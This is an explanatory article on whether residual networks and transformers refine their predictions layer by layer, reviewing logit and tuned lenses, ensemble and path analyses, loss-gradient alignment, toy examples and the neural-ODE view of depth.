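# Do residual networks refine their answers layer by layer?

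## What does it mean for a residual network to refine its answer?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing that vector. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the design, and networks of more than a hundred layers became practical to train. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use the same additive connection around each layer.

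Many researchers see the running vector as a draft of the network's answer because it passes through the whole network. In this view, an early layer produces a rough answer, later layers gradually improve it, and the last layer produces the finished prediction. This idea is usually called iterative refinement or iterative inference. Several tools for inspecting language models rely on it when they decode the vector partway through the network and present the result as the model's provisional answer.

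Some recent papers treat refinement as a consequence of the design. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the additive equations under a heading that pairs them with iterative refinement. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and claims that the additive structure "ensures" that information is preserved and incrementally refined. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, calls refinement a hypothesis but combines three claims in it, and a network could satisfy one without the others: that layers refine existing representations rather than learn new ones, that each layer improves the prediction, and that later layers correct the errors of earlier ones.

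### The running sum

Write h_l for the residual stream, the vector that the network carries at each position in its input, as it stands when layer l receives it. Layer l computes an update F_l(h_l) and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Applying this rule through all L layers gives the final state as a sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

In a language model, h_0 is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the input token. The sum is exact only if nothing acts on the state after each addition. The 2015 design applied a nonlinear function after every addition, so the sum was not exact for that design. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) moved that function inside the update and derived the sum above. The paper contrasted this sum with the final features of a plain network, which are a product of weight matrices applied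 to the input, ignoring the nonlinear steps.

Each update takes as its input the state that all the earlier updates produced, so the terms in the formula are not separate contributions. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) shows this by expanding the recursion. With two layers, the final state is h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0)), so the first update appears twice, once on its own and once inside the second. Expanded this way, a network of n layers has 2^n paths from input to output. The trained weights determine how strongly the later terms depend on the earlier ones.

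A transformer layer makes two additions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the common "pre-norm" form:

a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(h_l + a_l))

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and "pre-norm" means that it rescales only the copy that enters attention or the MLP, not the stream itself. After the last layer, the model applies Norm once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding W_U, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

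Most of the measurements that follow rest on two quantities. The cosine similarity of two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and large when q gives little probability to tokens that p makes likely. It is not symmetric in p and q, so it is not a distance, and a smooth fall in KL divergence does not by itself show that the predictions change smoothly from layer to layer.

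### Reading a prediction from the middle

The simplest way to look for a draft answer is to stop early and use the model's own readout:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U Norm(h_l)

This amounts to dropping all the remaining updates from the sum. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method, the logit lens, in a 2020 online post, *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The intermediate layers decoded to sensible guesses. For text ending in "an aut", for example, the top guess was at one point "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". The post described the input as changing immediately into a very different representation, which later layers smoothly refine into the prediction. This description rested partly on a plot of KL divergence to the final output. After a reader objected that KL divergence is not a distance, nostalgebraist added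 a note calling the picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence misleading.

The logit lens also failed outright on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that for the models BLOOM and OPT 125M its top guess was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. They diagnosed two faults. The missing updates may be far from zero on average, so that leaving them out shifts the state to somewhere the readout never normally operates. And the network may represent the same feature along different directions at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects both with an affine map, a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer:

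TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward the lens for learning things that the model has not learned. A later, related method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses an average derivative of later states instead of a fitted map.

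### Five senses of refinement

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) claims that these networks perform feature re-estimation, in which a run of layers keeps estimating the same features (the quantities that individual units encode) instead of building new ones from them. If a unit has the value a_k after layer k and is approaching the value A, then the error a_k − A should average zero over many inputs at every layer, and its spread should shrink with depth. Greff and colleagues measured the mean and spread of this error on 5,000 images in a 50-layer image network, whose layers fall into four stages with a change of dimension between them. The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth, where the early estimates were too low. The spread fell within every stage.

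Loss refinement means that each update lowers the loss that the final readout would give if applied to the current state. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) express this in terms of gradients. For a small update, the change in loss is approximately the dot product of the update with the gradient of the loss at h_l, so the cosine between the two should be negative. A large update can have a negative cosine and still overshoot, so they also measured the size of each update relative to the state, and the accuracy of the classifier when attached after each block.

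Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. For random vectors with the same number of dimensions (over eight million), the 5th percentile of the cosines was about −0.0006, so chance does not explain the result. The updates lean towards lower loss, but a cosine of magnitude 0.05 means that at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient, and this test does not measure what the rest does.

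The loss can also be computed directly at each layer. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to do this for GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word missing. The median loss against the true word fell almost without interruption through the 48 layers.

In prediction refinement, the prediction decoded from the state moves steadily towards the model's final prediction, whether that is right or wrong. A model that moves towards a false answer shows prediction refinement while its loss rises. The standard measurement is the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the final one, and Csordás and colleagues also measure the overlap between the two sets of top five tokens. These measurements all use a lens, so a jagged curve can come from the network or from the decoding.

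Smooth refinement concerns the shape of the path the state takes through the layers, regardless of the answer. The residual rule has the same form as the simplest numerical scheme for following a continuous process in small time steps, with each layer as one step. If a network works like this, neighbouring states should differ by small and similar angles, and neighbouring updates should point in nearly the same direction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) uses both angles and also compares models, since a deeper network should take finer steps.

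In convergent refinement, the updates shrink because the state approaches a fixed point, a vector that the layers no longer change. The idea fits looped models most naturally, since they apply one block repeatedly. In an ordinary network every layer has its own weights, so a layer may still change a state that the previous layer would leave alone. The obvious measure of convergence is the length of each update, ideally in absolute terms, because the ratio of update to state can fall just because the state grows. Csordás and colleagues point out that in a pre-norm transformer the stream tends to grow as contributions accumulate, while at the start of training every attention or MLP output has the same expected size. Later layers then make relatively smaller changes without any convergence.

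### Two rival accounts

Ensemble averaging can explain gradual improvement without refinement. Many layers do the same job, each with its own error, and summing their outputs cancels part of the error. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n attempts falls as 1/n. The running total improves with depth, but no layer has to read it and correct it, and the order of the layers should matter little.

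Veit and colleagues tested for this by damaging trained image networks. When they removed single blocks from a 110-layer residual network, accuracy barely changed except at the few blocks that change the image resolution. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting or swapping more blocks in the residual network raised the error smoothly, as removing members from an ensemble would. But feature re-estimation predicts much the same result. If all the layers in a stage work on one set of features, losing a single correction should also do little harm, and Greff and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their view. Robustness to deletion therefore counts against a strict chain of dependent steps, but it doesn't show whether the layers are averaging or refining.

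The angle between neighbouring updates can distinguish averaging from smooth refinement, because layers with independent errors should produce updates that correlate only weakly. But Liu and colleagues did not treat a large angle in a language model as conclusive on its own, so they trained small networks on data from known processes to learn what angles each regime produces.

In the older view of depth, called compositional computation, later layers use the results of earlier ones to compute something new. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, for example, such a network first finds the author and then looks up the birthplace. Csordás and colleagues reason that such a network should use more layers for problems with more steps, and should carry out the later steps in later layers, where the earlier results are available. In their main intervention, they skip one layer and measure how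 much each later layer's update changes relative to its normal size. Large changes show that later layers depend on the skipped one, but not whether they use its result to compute something new, because a layer that corrects an earlier answer also depends on that answer.

These accounts can be true of different parts of the same network. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the early blocks of their image networks tended to change the representation substantially, while the later ones made small improvements.

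### What addition leaves open

The residual rule doesn't determine which of these possibilities occurs. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer to a straight-line program, in which each component of the state gets its value exactly once and every later layer can look it up. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trained transformers under a constraint of this kind, where each module writes a new variable into a set of directions reserved for it. Both constructions add to the stream at every layer without revising anything already there.

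A small example without normalisation shows how much two additive networks can differ. The state has two coordinates, (h1, h2), and there are two tokens, A with logit h1 and B with logit −h1. Networks P and Q have three layers each and share the same initial and final states. The KL divergences are from the final distribution to the one the logit lens gives, in natural-log units.

| Layers applied | P: state | P: probability of A | P: KL | Q: state | Q: probability of A | Q: KL |
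|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.68 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.11 | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.01 | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0 | (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0 |

P refines its prediction, but Q does not. Q contains the answer after one layer, but in the second coordinate, which the readout ignores. Its last update, (3, −3), moves the answer to the first coordinate, which the readout uses, and erases it from the second. Anyone who looked at Q through the logit lens would conclude that the network didn't compute the answer until the last layer.

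The same example shows how the other senses differ. If A is the correct token, the gradient of the loss points along (−1, 0) at every state, so each of P's updates has a cosine of −1 with it. Q's first update has a cosine of 0 and its last about −0.71. P's three steps are identical, so P is perfectly smooth but not convergent, because the steps never get shorter. Relative to the size of the state, P's third step is half as large as its second, but only because the state has grown.

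We can add a mirror-image input whose answer is B, on which P moves through (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) to (−3, 0), and Q reaches the same point by way of (0, −3). Averaged over the two inputs, the error of each coordinate relative to its final value is zero at every layer in both networks, so Q passes the zero-mean test for feature re-estimation. But the spread of the errors distinguishes Q from P. In P, the size of the error in the first coordinate shrinks from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. In Q, it stays at 3 until the last layer, and the size of the error in the second coordinate rises from 0 to 3 before returning to 0.

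Deleting a layer also distinguishes the networks, once we specify how they compute their updates. Suppose each layer of P adds a step based on evidence from elsewhere in the text, regardless of the current state, while Q's third layer moves the contents of the second coordinate into the first. Without its first layer, P still gives A a probability of 0.98, but Q's probability for A falls back to 0.50.

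A tuned lens fitted on both inputs could learn to map Q's second coordinate onto the first. It would then read 0.50, 0.998, 0.998, 0.998, with the answer appearing in one step and not changing afterward. Neither lens shows gradual improvement in Q, but the tuned lens shows the answer two layers earlier. Real unembeddings have far more tokens than dimensions and rarely ignore a direction completely, so a hidden answer in a real model would more likely decode to irrelevant tokens than to an even split. The post that introduced the logit lens describes a similar hypothetical model, which rotates its state at every layer, loses no information and performs the same computation as GPT-2. The logit lens would return nonsense for that model. The additive design permits such a model, so if trained networks tend to look more like P, the reason must be that training favours it.

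## Why would skip connections produce refinement?

A network can follow the additive rule without refining anything, so any refinement must come from training. Three early papers on image networks offered explanations. Greff and colleagues proposed that neighbouring layers re-estimate the same features. Veit and colleagues proposed that a residual network behaves like a collection of shallower ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed that training pushes every update towards lower loss. More recently, *Is One Layer Enough?* cites both the Greff and the Jastrzębski papers for its refinement hypothesis.

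### Re-estimating the same features

Greff and colleagues started from a puzzle. If every layer built a new level of representation out of the previous one, removing a layer should ruin the input to the next, yet residual networks survive this. Their answer was that a new level begins only between stages, where the network changes the dimensions of its state. Within a stage, the first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the rest improve it. (A block is a few layers with a single skip connection around them.)

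This account requires the error a_k − A to average zero at every block. Subtracting the requirement for block k−1 from the one for block k removes the unknown final value A:

E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = E[F_k] = 0

So every update must average zero. The paper calls this a reasonable assumption, especially for networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel across a batch of images.

The requirement is weak. It would be met even if each block changed a feature by an independent random amount with mean zero, so that no block corrected earlier errors. If A is the feature's value at the end of the stage, the error a_k − A is minus the sum of the updates still to come. Its mean is zero, and its variance falls from block to block because fewer updates remain. The measurements on the 50-layer network would therefore look much the same for this random walk as for refinement.

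The images that activate a unit give more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce pictures from a study by Chu, Yang and Tadinada that track one filter across the three blocks of a stage. Of the nine image patches that activated the filter most in the first block, six were bright reflections and three were light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The filter seems to have kept detecting the same feature, using more of the surroundings to do so.

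Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, examined every channel in all but the first block of an 18-layer network. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly excites the incoming stream and another that strongly excites the block's own output, then took the ratio of the channel's response to the first image to its response to the second, after the addition. A high ratio means the old feature passes through, a ratio near 1 means the two are mixed, and a low ratio means the block overwrites the old feature. Blocks that change the dimensions mostly overwrote, as the re-estimation account predicts. Most of the other blocks showed a wide range of behaviour, but the last block overwrote all of its channels even though it changes no dimensions. Longon saw signs that the old and new features there had become similar, in which case the block replaced each feature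 with a similar one. The network also has only two blocks per stage, which leaves little room for a long run of re-estimation.

The re-estimation account overlaps with averaging more than the names suggest. Greff and colleagues also derive the highway network, a gated relative of the residual network, in which each layer mixes the old value with a newly computed one, H:

a_k = T·H + (1 − T)·a_(k−1)

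The learned gate T, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of H is mixed with the old value. If H and the old value are unbiased estimates of A with independent errors, the mixture with the smallest variance weights each in proportion to the other's variance. A layer that does this refines the old estimate by averaging a new one into it.

The gate made a large difference in one of their experiments, which varied two layers inside a small language model and measured its perplexity (lower is better). Gated layers that could scale down the old value reached about 79. Plain residual layers reached 91.3, even with four layers instead of two, and layers without any skip connection reached 92.6. They argue that this is because the task requires the network to replace some features entirely depending on others, which pure addition does poorly.

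### Many short paths

Each path in the expansion by Veit and colleagues is one choice of which blocks to enter and which to skip. The 110-layer network in their deletion tests has 54 blocks and classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The number of blocks on a path follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 27, and more than 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35 blocks.

Removing a single block barely affected this network, but larger deletions hurt its performance. Removing ten random blocks left 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number, and raised the error from about 6% to around 20%. Removing twenty reduced performance severely. The network also tolerated some shuffling of its blocks, although this sends features through them in orders that never occurred in training.

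They explain the tolerance by path length. After d deletions, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, about 10% of the ten-block paths survive but only about 0.04% of the 27-block paths. Deletion would therefore do little harm if the short paths did most of the work.

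To find out whether they do, the researchers sampled single paths through the trained network and measured how much gradient reached the input along each. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They multiplied the gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference not statistically significant. Training evidently does not need the longest paths. But this experiment doesn't show that the blocks work independently, because each batch still passed through a chain of 23 blocks in which later blocks used the output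 of earlier ones.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) shortened the chain of blocks by giving each block several parallel residual functions. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. At eight layers, with 23 functions per block, the error rose to 7.37%. For this task, parallel functions can replace most of the sequential layers, but some depth still helps.

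A true ensemble adds or averages its members' outputs. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether residual networks do this. They ran an 18-layer network, which has eight blocks, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with every possible subset of blocks switched off. The average of the 256 outputs gave the same class as the full network, out of 1,000 classes, for only 0.6% of the images. For a 34-layer network with 16 blocks, no simple sum or average matched the full network on more than 2.5%.

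They also measured how strongly the blocks interact. For two blocks, the interaction is the output with both on, minus the output with only the first on, minus the output with only the second on, plus the output with neither on. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. Every interaction would be zero if the blocks' effects just added up, but the largest share of the total squared interaction came from groups of five when there were eight blocks, and from groups of ten when there were sixteen.

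Part of that peak is arithmetic, because an interaction among k blocks combines 2^k outputs with alternating signs and so tends to grow with k even if the outputs are unrelated. With unrelated random outputs, the average group size, weighted by squared interaction, would be 5.3 for eight blocks and 10.7 for sixteen. Yan and colleagues measured 5.0 and 9.9. Their result is strong evidence against additivity, but weak evidence that particular groups of five blocks work together. It is also compatible with the deletion tests, in which blocks looked independent when only a few were missing. A typical subset in Yan and colleagues' measurement switches off half of the network, and the 54-block network already failed badly with twenty blocks missing.

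The size of the updates decides how good the ensemble description is. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each update by a factor λ and expand the whole stack of n blocks in powers of it:

h_n = h_0 + λ Σ F_i(h_0) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F′_j(h_0) F_i(h_0) + O(λ³)

In the λ term, every block takes the original input, so this term is a sum of separate shallow networks. The λ² term contains the derivative F′_j and describes how block j responds to what an earlier block i added. The first sum runs over n blocks and the second over about n²/2 pairs of blocks. Setting λ = 1/n, the step size that theories of continuous depth also use, turns the first sum into an average. But the λ² term then stays roughly the same size as the network gets deeper, so the dependence between blocks doesn't disappear. Dherin and Munn obtained better test accuracy with larger values of λ, close to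 1/√n, and those networks are further from a plain ensemble.

### Descending the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues tried to derive refinement from the training objective. Write Loss(h) for the loss that the final classifier would give if it read the state h directly, and g_j for the gradient of this loss at h_j. The derivation starts at the end of the network, where the last block adds its update:

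Loss(h_L) = Loss(h_(L−1) + F_(L−1))

If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion around h_(L−1) gives

Loss(h_L) = Loss(h_(L−1)) + F_(L−1) · g_(L−1) + O(‖F_(L−1)‖²)

The first term on the right has the same form as the left side, one block earlier, so the same step applies to it:

Loss(h_(L−1)) = Loss(h_(L−2)) + F_(L−2) · g_(L−2) + O(‖F_(L−2)‖²)

Substituting and continuing back to block i gives

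Loss(h_L) = Loss(h_i) + Σ F_j · g_j + Σ O(‖F_j‖²), with both sums running from j = i to L−1

(The paper's equation mistakenly starts the sum at j = 1.) Training lowers the left side. The researchers conclude that this encourages each product F_j · g_j to be negative, so that every block takes something like a gradient descent step on the state instead of the weights.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four designs: the standard 110-layer network, a wide network with fewer blocks, and two networks they designed without convolutions between stages. The cosine between update and gradient was negative in every block, on both training and validation images, and more strongly negative in the later blocks. In the last block of the 110-layer network it was about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 coordinates, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016. The alignment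 is therefore stronger than chance would explain, but the part of the update that lies along the gradient accounts for only about 1% of the update's squared length.

Early and late blocks differed most in the two custom designs. The first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it received, and removing that block destroyed accuracy. Later updates were much smaller, and most of the later blocks were dispensable. The contrast was milder in the standard and wide networks, which have convolutions between stages with no skip connection around them. Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that these convolutions build much of the new representations. Without them, the first residual blocks have to build those representations.

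They also attached the final classifier after each block of the last stage, and accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. In the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, much of the gain came from borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. The average loss on training images fell at each of these blocks, but on test images it rose after the last one, even though refinement is clearest in this part of the network.

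If late blocks all make the same kind of small correction, one block should be able to replace many. The researchers first applied the last block of a trained network 20 extra times. The activations exploded, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain is about five images. The test loss went up.

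They then trained a 110-layer network in which all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared one set of weights. It reached a lower validation accuracy than an ordinary 38-layer network with about the same number of parameters. Applying the same operation repeatedly made the activations and gradients explode at the start of training. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation, with a small initial scale, largely fixed this. The test error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62%, against 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the 110-layer network without sharing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network with shared weights did slightly worse than the 38-layer one (29.94% against 29.66%), and the 110-layer network without sharing did clearly better than both (27.54%). The late blocks have a lot in common, but they don't all apply the same correction.

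Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, examined both what residual networks can compute and what they learn to compute. In their simplest task, a network had to recover two numbers after each had been multiplied by a fixed factor. They built a residual network by hand in which every block computes the remaining error and corrects the estimate, which shows that the design can express convergent refinement. Networks that they trained on the task also reached the right answer, and the ordinary one still performed well without its fourth block. But when they kept applying the last block, the estimate moved away from the answer, even in a network that used the same weights in every block. Larger networks trained on image tasks did not generally converge either, and forcing them to converge lowered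 their accuracy. A network can therefore perform well with a block removed even if it hasn't learned a procedure that converges on its answer.

### Training constrains only the total

The derivation by Jastrzębski and colleagues has an exact counterpart that needs no approximation:

Loss(h_L) = Loss(h_i) + Σ [Loss(h_(j+1)) − Loss(h_j)]

This holds for any sequence of states, including those of a network without skip connections, provided the final classifier can be applied to them all. Training lowers the total but doesn't constrain any single difference. In the two toy networks from the previous section, if A is the correct token, P's three layers change the loss by −0.57, −0.11 and −0.02, while Q's change it by 0, 0 and −0.69. The totals are equal up to rounding, so the training objective doesn't favor either network.

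The toy networks also show why the updates must be small. P's first-order terms add up to −1.27, but its loss falls by only 0.69. Q's single non-zero term is −3, which would take the loss far below zero. If P covered the same distance in thirty steps instead of three, its first-order total would be −0.74, close to the true change of −0.69.

Real networks don't clearly meet this condition. The first blocks in the custom designs clearly violate it, since their updates are twice as long as the state. Yan and colleagues tested two standard networks by shrinking all the updates by a common factor without retraining. With updates at 95% of their original size, the 18-layer network kept its prediction on 94% of images. At 80%, it kept its prediction on 73% of images, and at 50%, on only 5%. Interactions among large groups of blocks weakened as the updates shrank, as the theory predicts, but by then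 the network was giving different answers. The test probably exaggerates the problem, since the later blocks had never trained on such inputs. Even so, it indicates that the first-order terms don't dominate when these networks run normally.

The route that gradients take through the network gives a better reason to expect some refinement. Suppose training shifts the update of block j by a small vector δ. The final state then changes by approximately

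(I + F′_(L−1)) … (I + F′_(j+1)) δ

where F′_k is the derivative of block k's update with respect to its input. Multiplying this out gives δ itself plus terms that pass through later blocks. The bare δ comes from the skip connections, and it pushes block j to write something that the final classifier can use directly. The other terms push it to write something that later blocks can use. A block near the end has few blocks after it, so the direct term carries a lot of weight. Near the start, the other routes dominate: in the measurements by Veit and colleagues, most of the gradient at the input had come back through 5 to 17 blocks. This would explain why late blocks make small corrections and early ones prepare material for them. It doesn't imply an even division of labour, because once one block has removed the error, the gradient becomes small for all the others too.

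Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, study this freedom directly. They define the error after block i as the distance between the target and the current state,

ε_i = ‖f(x_0) − x_i‖

and call the sequence ε_0, ε_1, …, ε_N the error trajectory. End-to-end training, which applies the loss only at the last layer, minimises ε_N and leaves the other errors free. They can rise while the network reorganises its representation, stay level for many layers, or fall only at the end. The paper concludes that the trajectory is generally non-monotonic. It also proves that a trajectory whose error never rises exists for any continuous target. At each step, a block either reduces the worst-case error or outputs zero and leaves the error as it was. Since doing nothing is always an option, the theorem shows that refinement is possible but gives no reason to think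 that ordinary training finds it.

In practice, the state and the target usually have different dimensions, so Wang and colleagues read each layer through the final classifier. These are their results for a 24-layer vision transformer, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, after end-to-end training on ImageNet:

| Layers applied | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 7.01 |
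| 8 | 0.13 | 6.87 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 6.84 |
| 18 | 2.43 | 6.57 |
| 20 | 12.29 | 6.30 |
| 22 | 49.38 | 5.11 |
| 24 | 76.70 | 1.30 |

Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.1% and a loss of 6.91. The network stays near those values for sixteen layers, and two-thirds of the total drop in loss happens in the last two. This is much closer to Q than to P. The loss barely rises anywhere in this network, but reversals do occur elsewhere. In a pretrained 12-layer vision transformer that the researchers trained further on ImageNet, the loss rose from 7.42 after two layers to 7.60 after four, and ended at 1.72. Convolutional residual networks on smaller image sets behaved more like the early papers describe, with accuracy generally rising from block to block. Adding a loss at every layer made the answer readable at much earlier layers in the same transformer designs, so the additive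 rule doesn't force the answer to appear late.

A flat curve has two possible explanations, because the intermediate loss is measured by applying the final classifier to intermediate states. After sixteen layers, the vision transformer may not yet have computed the image's class. Or its state may already encode the class in directions that the final classifier doesn't use, as Q's does after one layer. Training a new classifier on the sixteenth layer's states could help distinguish these cases.

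The same difficulty limits the evidence for loss refinement in the 110-layer network. Its final classifier can be applied only to the outputs of the last 18 of the 54 blocks, because earlier states have different dimensions. For the other 36 blocks, the gradient has to be computed through the later part of the network. A negative cosine between a block's update and this gradient suggests that the update helps the remaining blocks reach a lower loss, but a block that prepares an intermediate result would also do that. A negative cosine is most reliable as direct evidence of refinement in the last few blocks, where the remaining updates are small and the state already resembles the classifier's training inputs.

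## Is the path through the layers smooth?

A deeper residual network could do the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps. In the limit of infinite depth, the layers become moments in time and the residual stream traces a continuous curve. This idea is the strictest version of smooth refinement, and it predicts how updates and loss change as networks get deeper.

### Layers as time steps

Suppose a point h moves with a velocity φ that depends on its position and on the time s, which runs from 0 to 1:

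dh/ds = φ(h, s)

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Euler's method approximates its solution by moving in a straight line for a short time 1/L, recomputing the velocity and moving again:

h_(l+1) = h_l + (1/L) φ(h_l, l/L)

This is the residual rule with F_l(h) = (1/L) φ(h, l/L). A neural ODE is the continuous version. It uses a neural network as φ and leaves the choice of steps to a numerical solver.

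Any residual network of fixed depth fits the formula, because some φ always has the right values at L moments. The comparison is informative only as depth grows. Each update must then shrink as 1/L, and the weights must change gradually from layer to layer, so that φ is smooth in time.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, prove a bound on the distance between the network's states and the continuous curve:

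‖h_l − h(l/L)‖ ≤ C (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

K limits how fast the velocity changes with position, and C is the largest acceleration in the region the curve passes through. If C stays fixed, the distance shrinks as 1/L. But if neighbouring layers compute unrelated functions, the velocity changes by a fixed amount within a time of 1/L, so the acceleration grows in proportion to L and the bound stops shrinking.

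One of their examples has a single weight per layer, alternating between 1 and −1, and an update equal to the weight squared divided by L. Starting from 0, the network reaches 1 at any depth. An ODE whose weight changes linearly between 1 and −1 reaches only 1/3, the average of the squared weight. But this mismatch depends on interpolating the weights. The updates are all equal, so an ODE that interpolates the updates instead also reaches 1.

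Whether the path is smooth depends partly on the function the network has to learn. In one dimension, two solutions of an ODE can't cross, because if they met they would have the same velocity from then on. They therefore can't reverse the order of their inputs. The map from x to x²/2 keeps positive inputs in order, but the map from x to −x²/2 reverses them. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer residual networks on both. The states followed smooth, separate paths for the first function and jagged, crossing paths for the second. Paths can cross in a residual network because the state moves in discrete steps, which can jump over a neighbouring path.

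Training can preserve smoothness that is already there. When the states of two neighbouring layers are close, the gradients that reach them are close too, so layers that start with similar weights receive similar changes. Sander and colleagues prove this for networks whose updates are linear in the state. If neighbouring weights in a network of L layers start within about 1/L of each other and the initial loss is small enough, they stay that close throughout training, and the network approaches an ODE as depth grows. Ordinary random initialisation doesn't start neighbouring weights that close, because it draws each layer's weights independently.

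Adding the factor 1/L to the updates of a standard 101-layer image network left its ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.9% against 77.8%. This is weak evidence about smoothness because only one depth was tested, and the weights can grow to offset the factor. A harder test was to run the network backwards, recovering each state from the next by subtracting the update computed at the later state. If the steps are small, the recovered states are nearly exact, and training can use them to save memory. The method failed in a stage of 23 blocks in the 101-layer network. It worked for a network with 100 blocks per stage that started from shared weights, and fine-tuning raised that network's ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. The error in the recovered states depends on the size of the updates, not on how similar neighbouring layers are, so the failure suggests that a standard network's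 steps are too large.

### How trained weights change with depth

*Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) checked the two conditions by training networks at many depths, up to 10,321 layers on a small synthetic problem. It measured how the weights shrank with depth and whether a smooth curve could describe them. It found three patterns, none of which matched the neural ODE.

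With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights did vary smoothly from layer to layer. But they shrank with depth, roughly as L^(−0.3) on the synthetic problem, while a shared factor in front of each update shrank as L^(−0.7). The total update therefore scaled as about 1/L, as an ODE requires. Since the weights inside tanh became small, tanh received inputs near zero, where it is almost a straight line. The limit is an ODE that is linear in the state:

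dh/ds = A(s) h + b(s)

The nonlinearity has disappeared from it, whereas a neural ODE keeps it.

With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the weights had a smooth trend plus a random-looking part. The running sum of the weights over the layers looked like a random walk. When Cohen and colleagues removed the random part, the training loss became about ten times larger, so the network's performance depended on it. As layers are added, the natural limit is a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise changes the state at every moment. Its path is continuous but too jagged to have a velocity, and adding layers never makes neighbouring updates point in nearly the same direction. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, so this limit is a plausible extrapolation for ReLU.

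In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest weights barely shrank as the networks got deeper. Cohen and colleagues infer that a few layers carry large weights while most of the others contribute little, and such a network has no continuous limit. This trend is less certain than in the other two cases because the depths ranged only from 8 to 121 and the networks had no batch normalisation.

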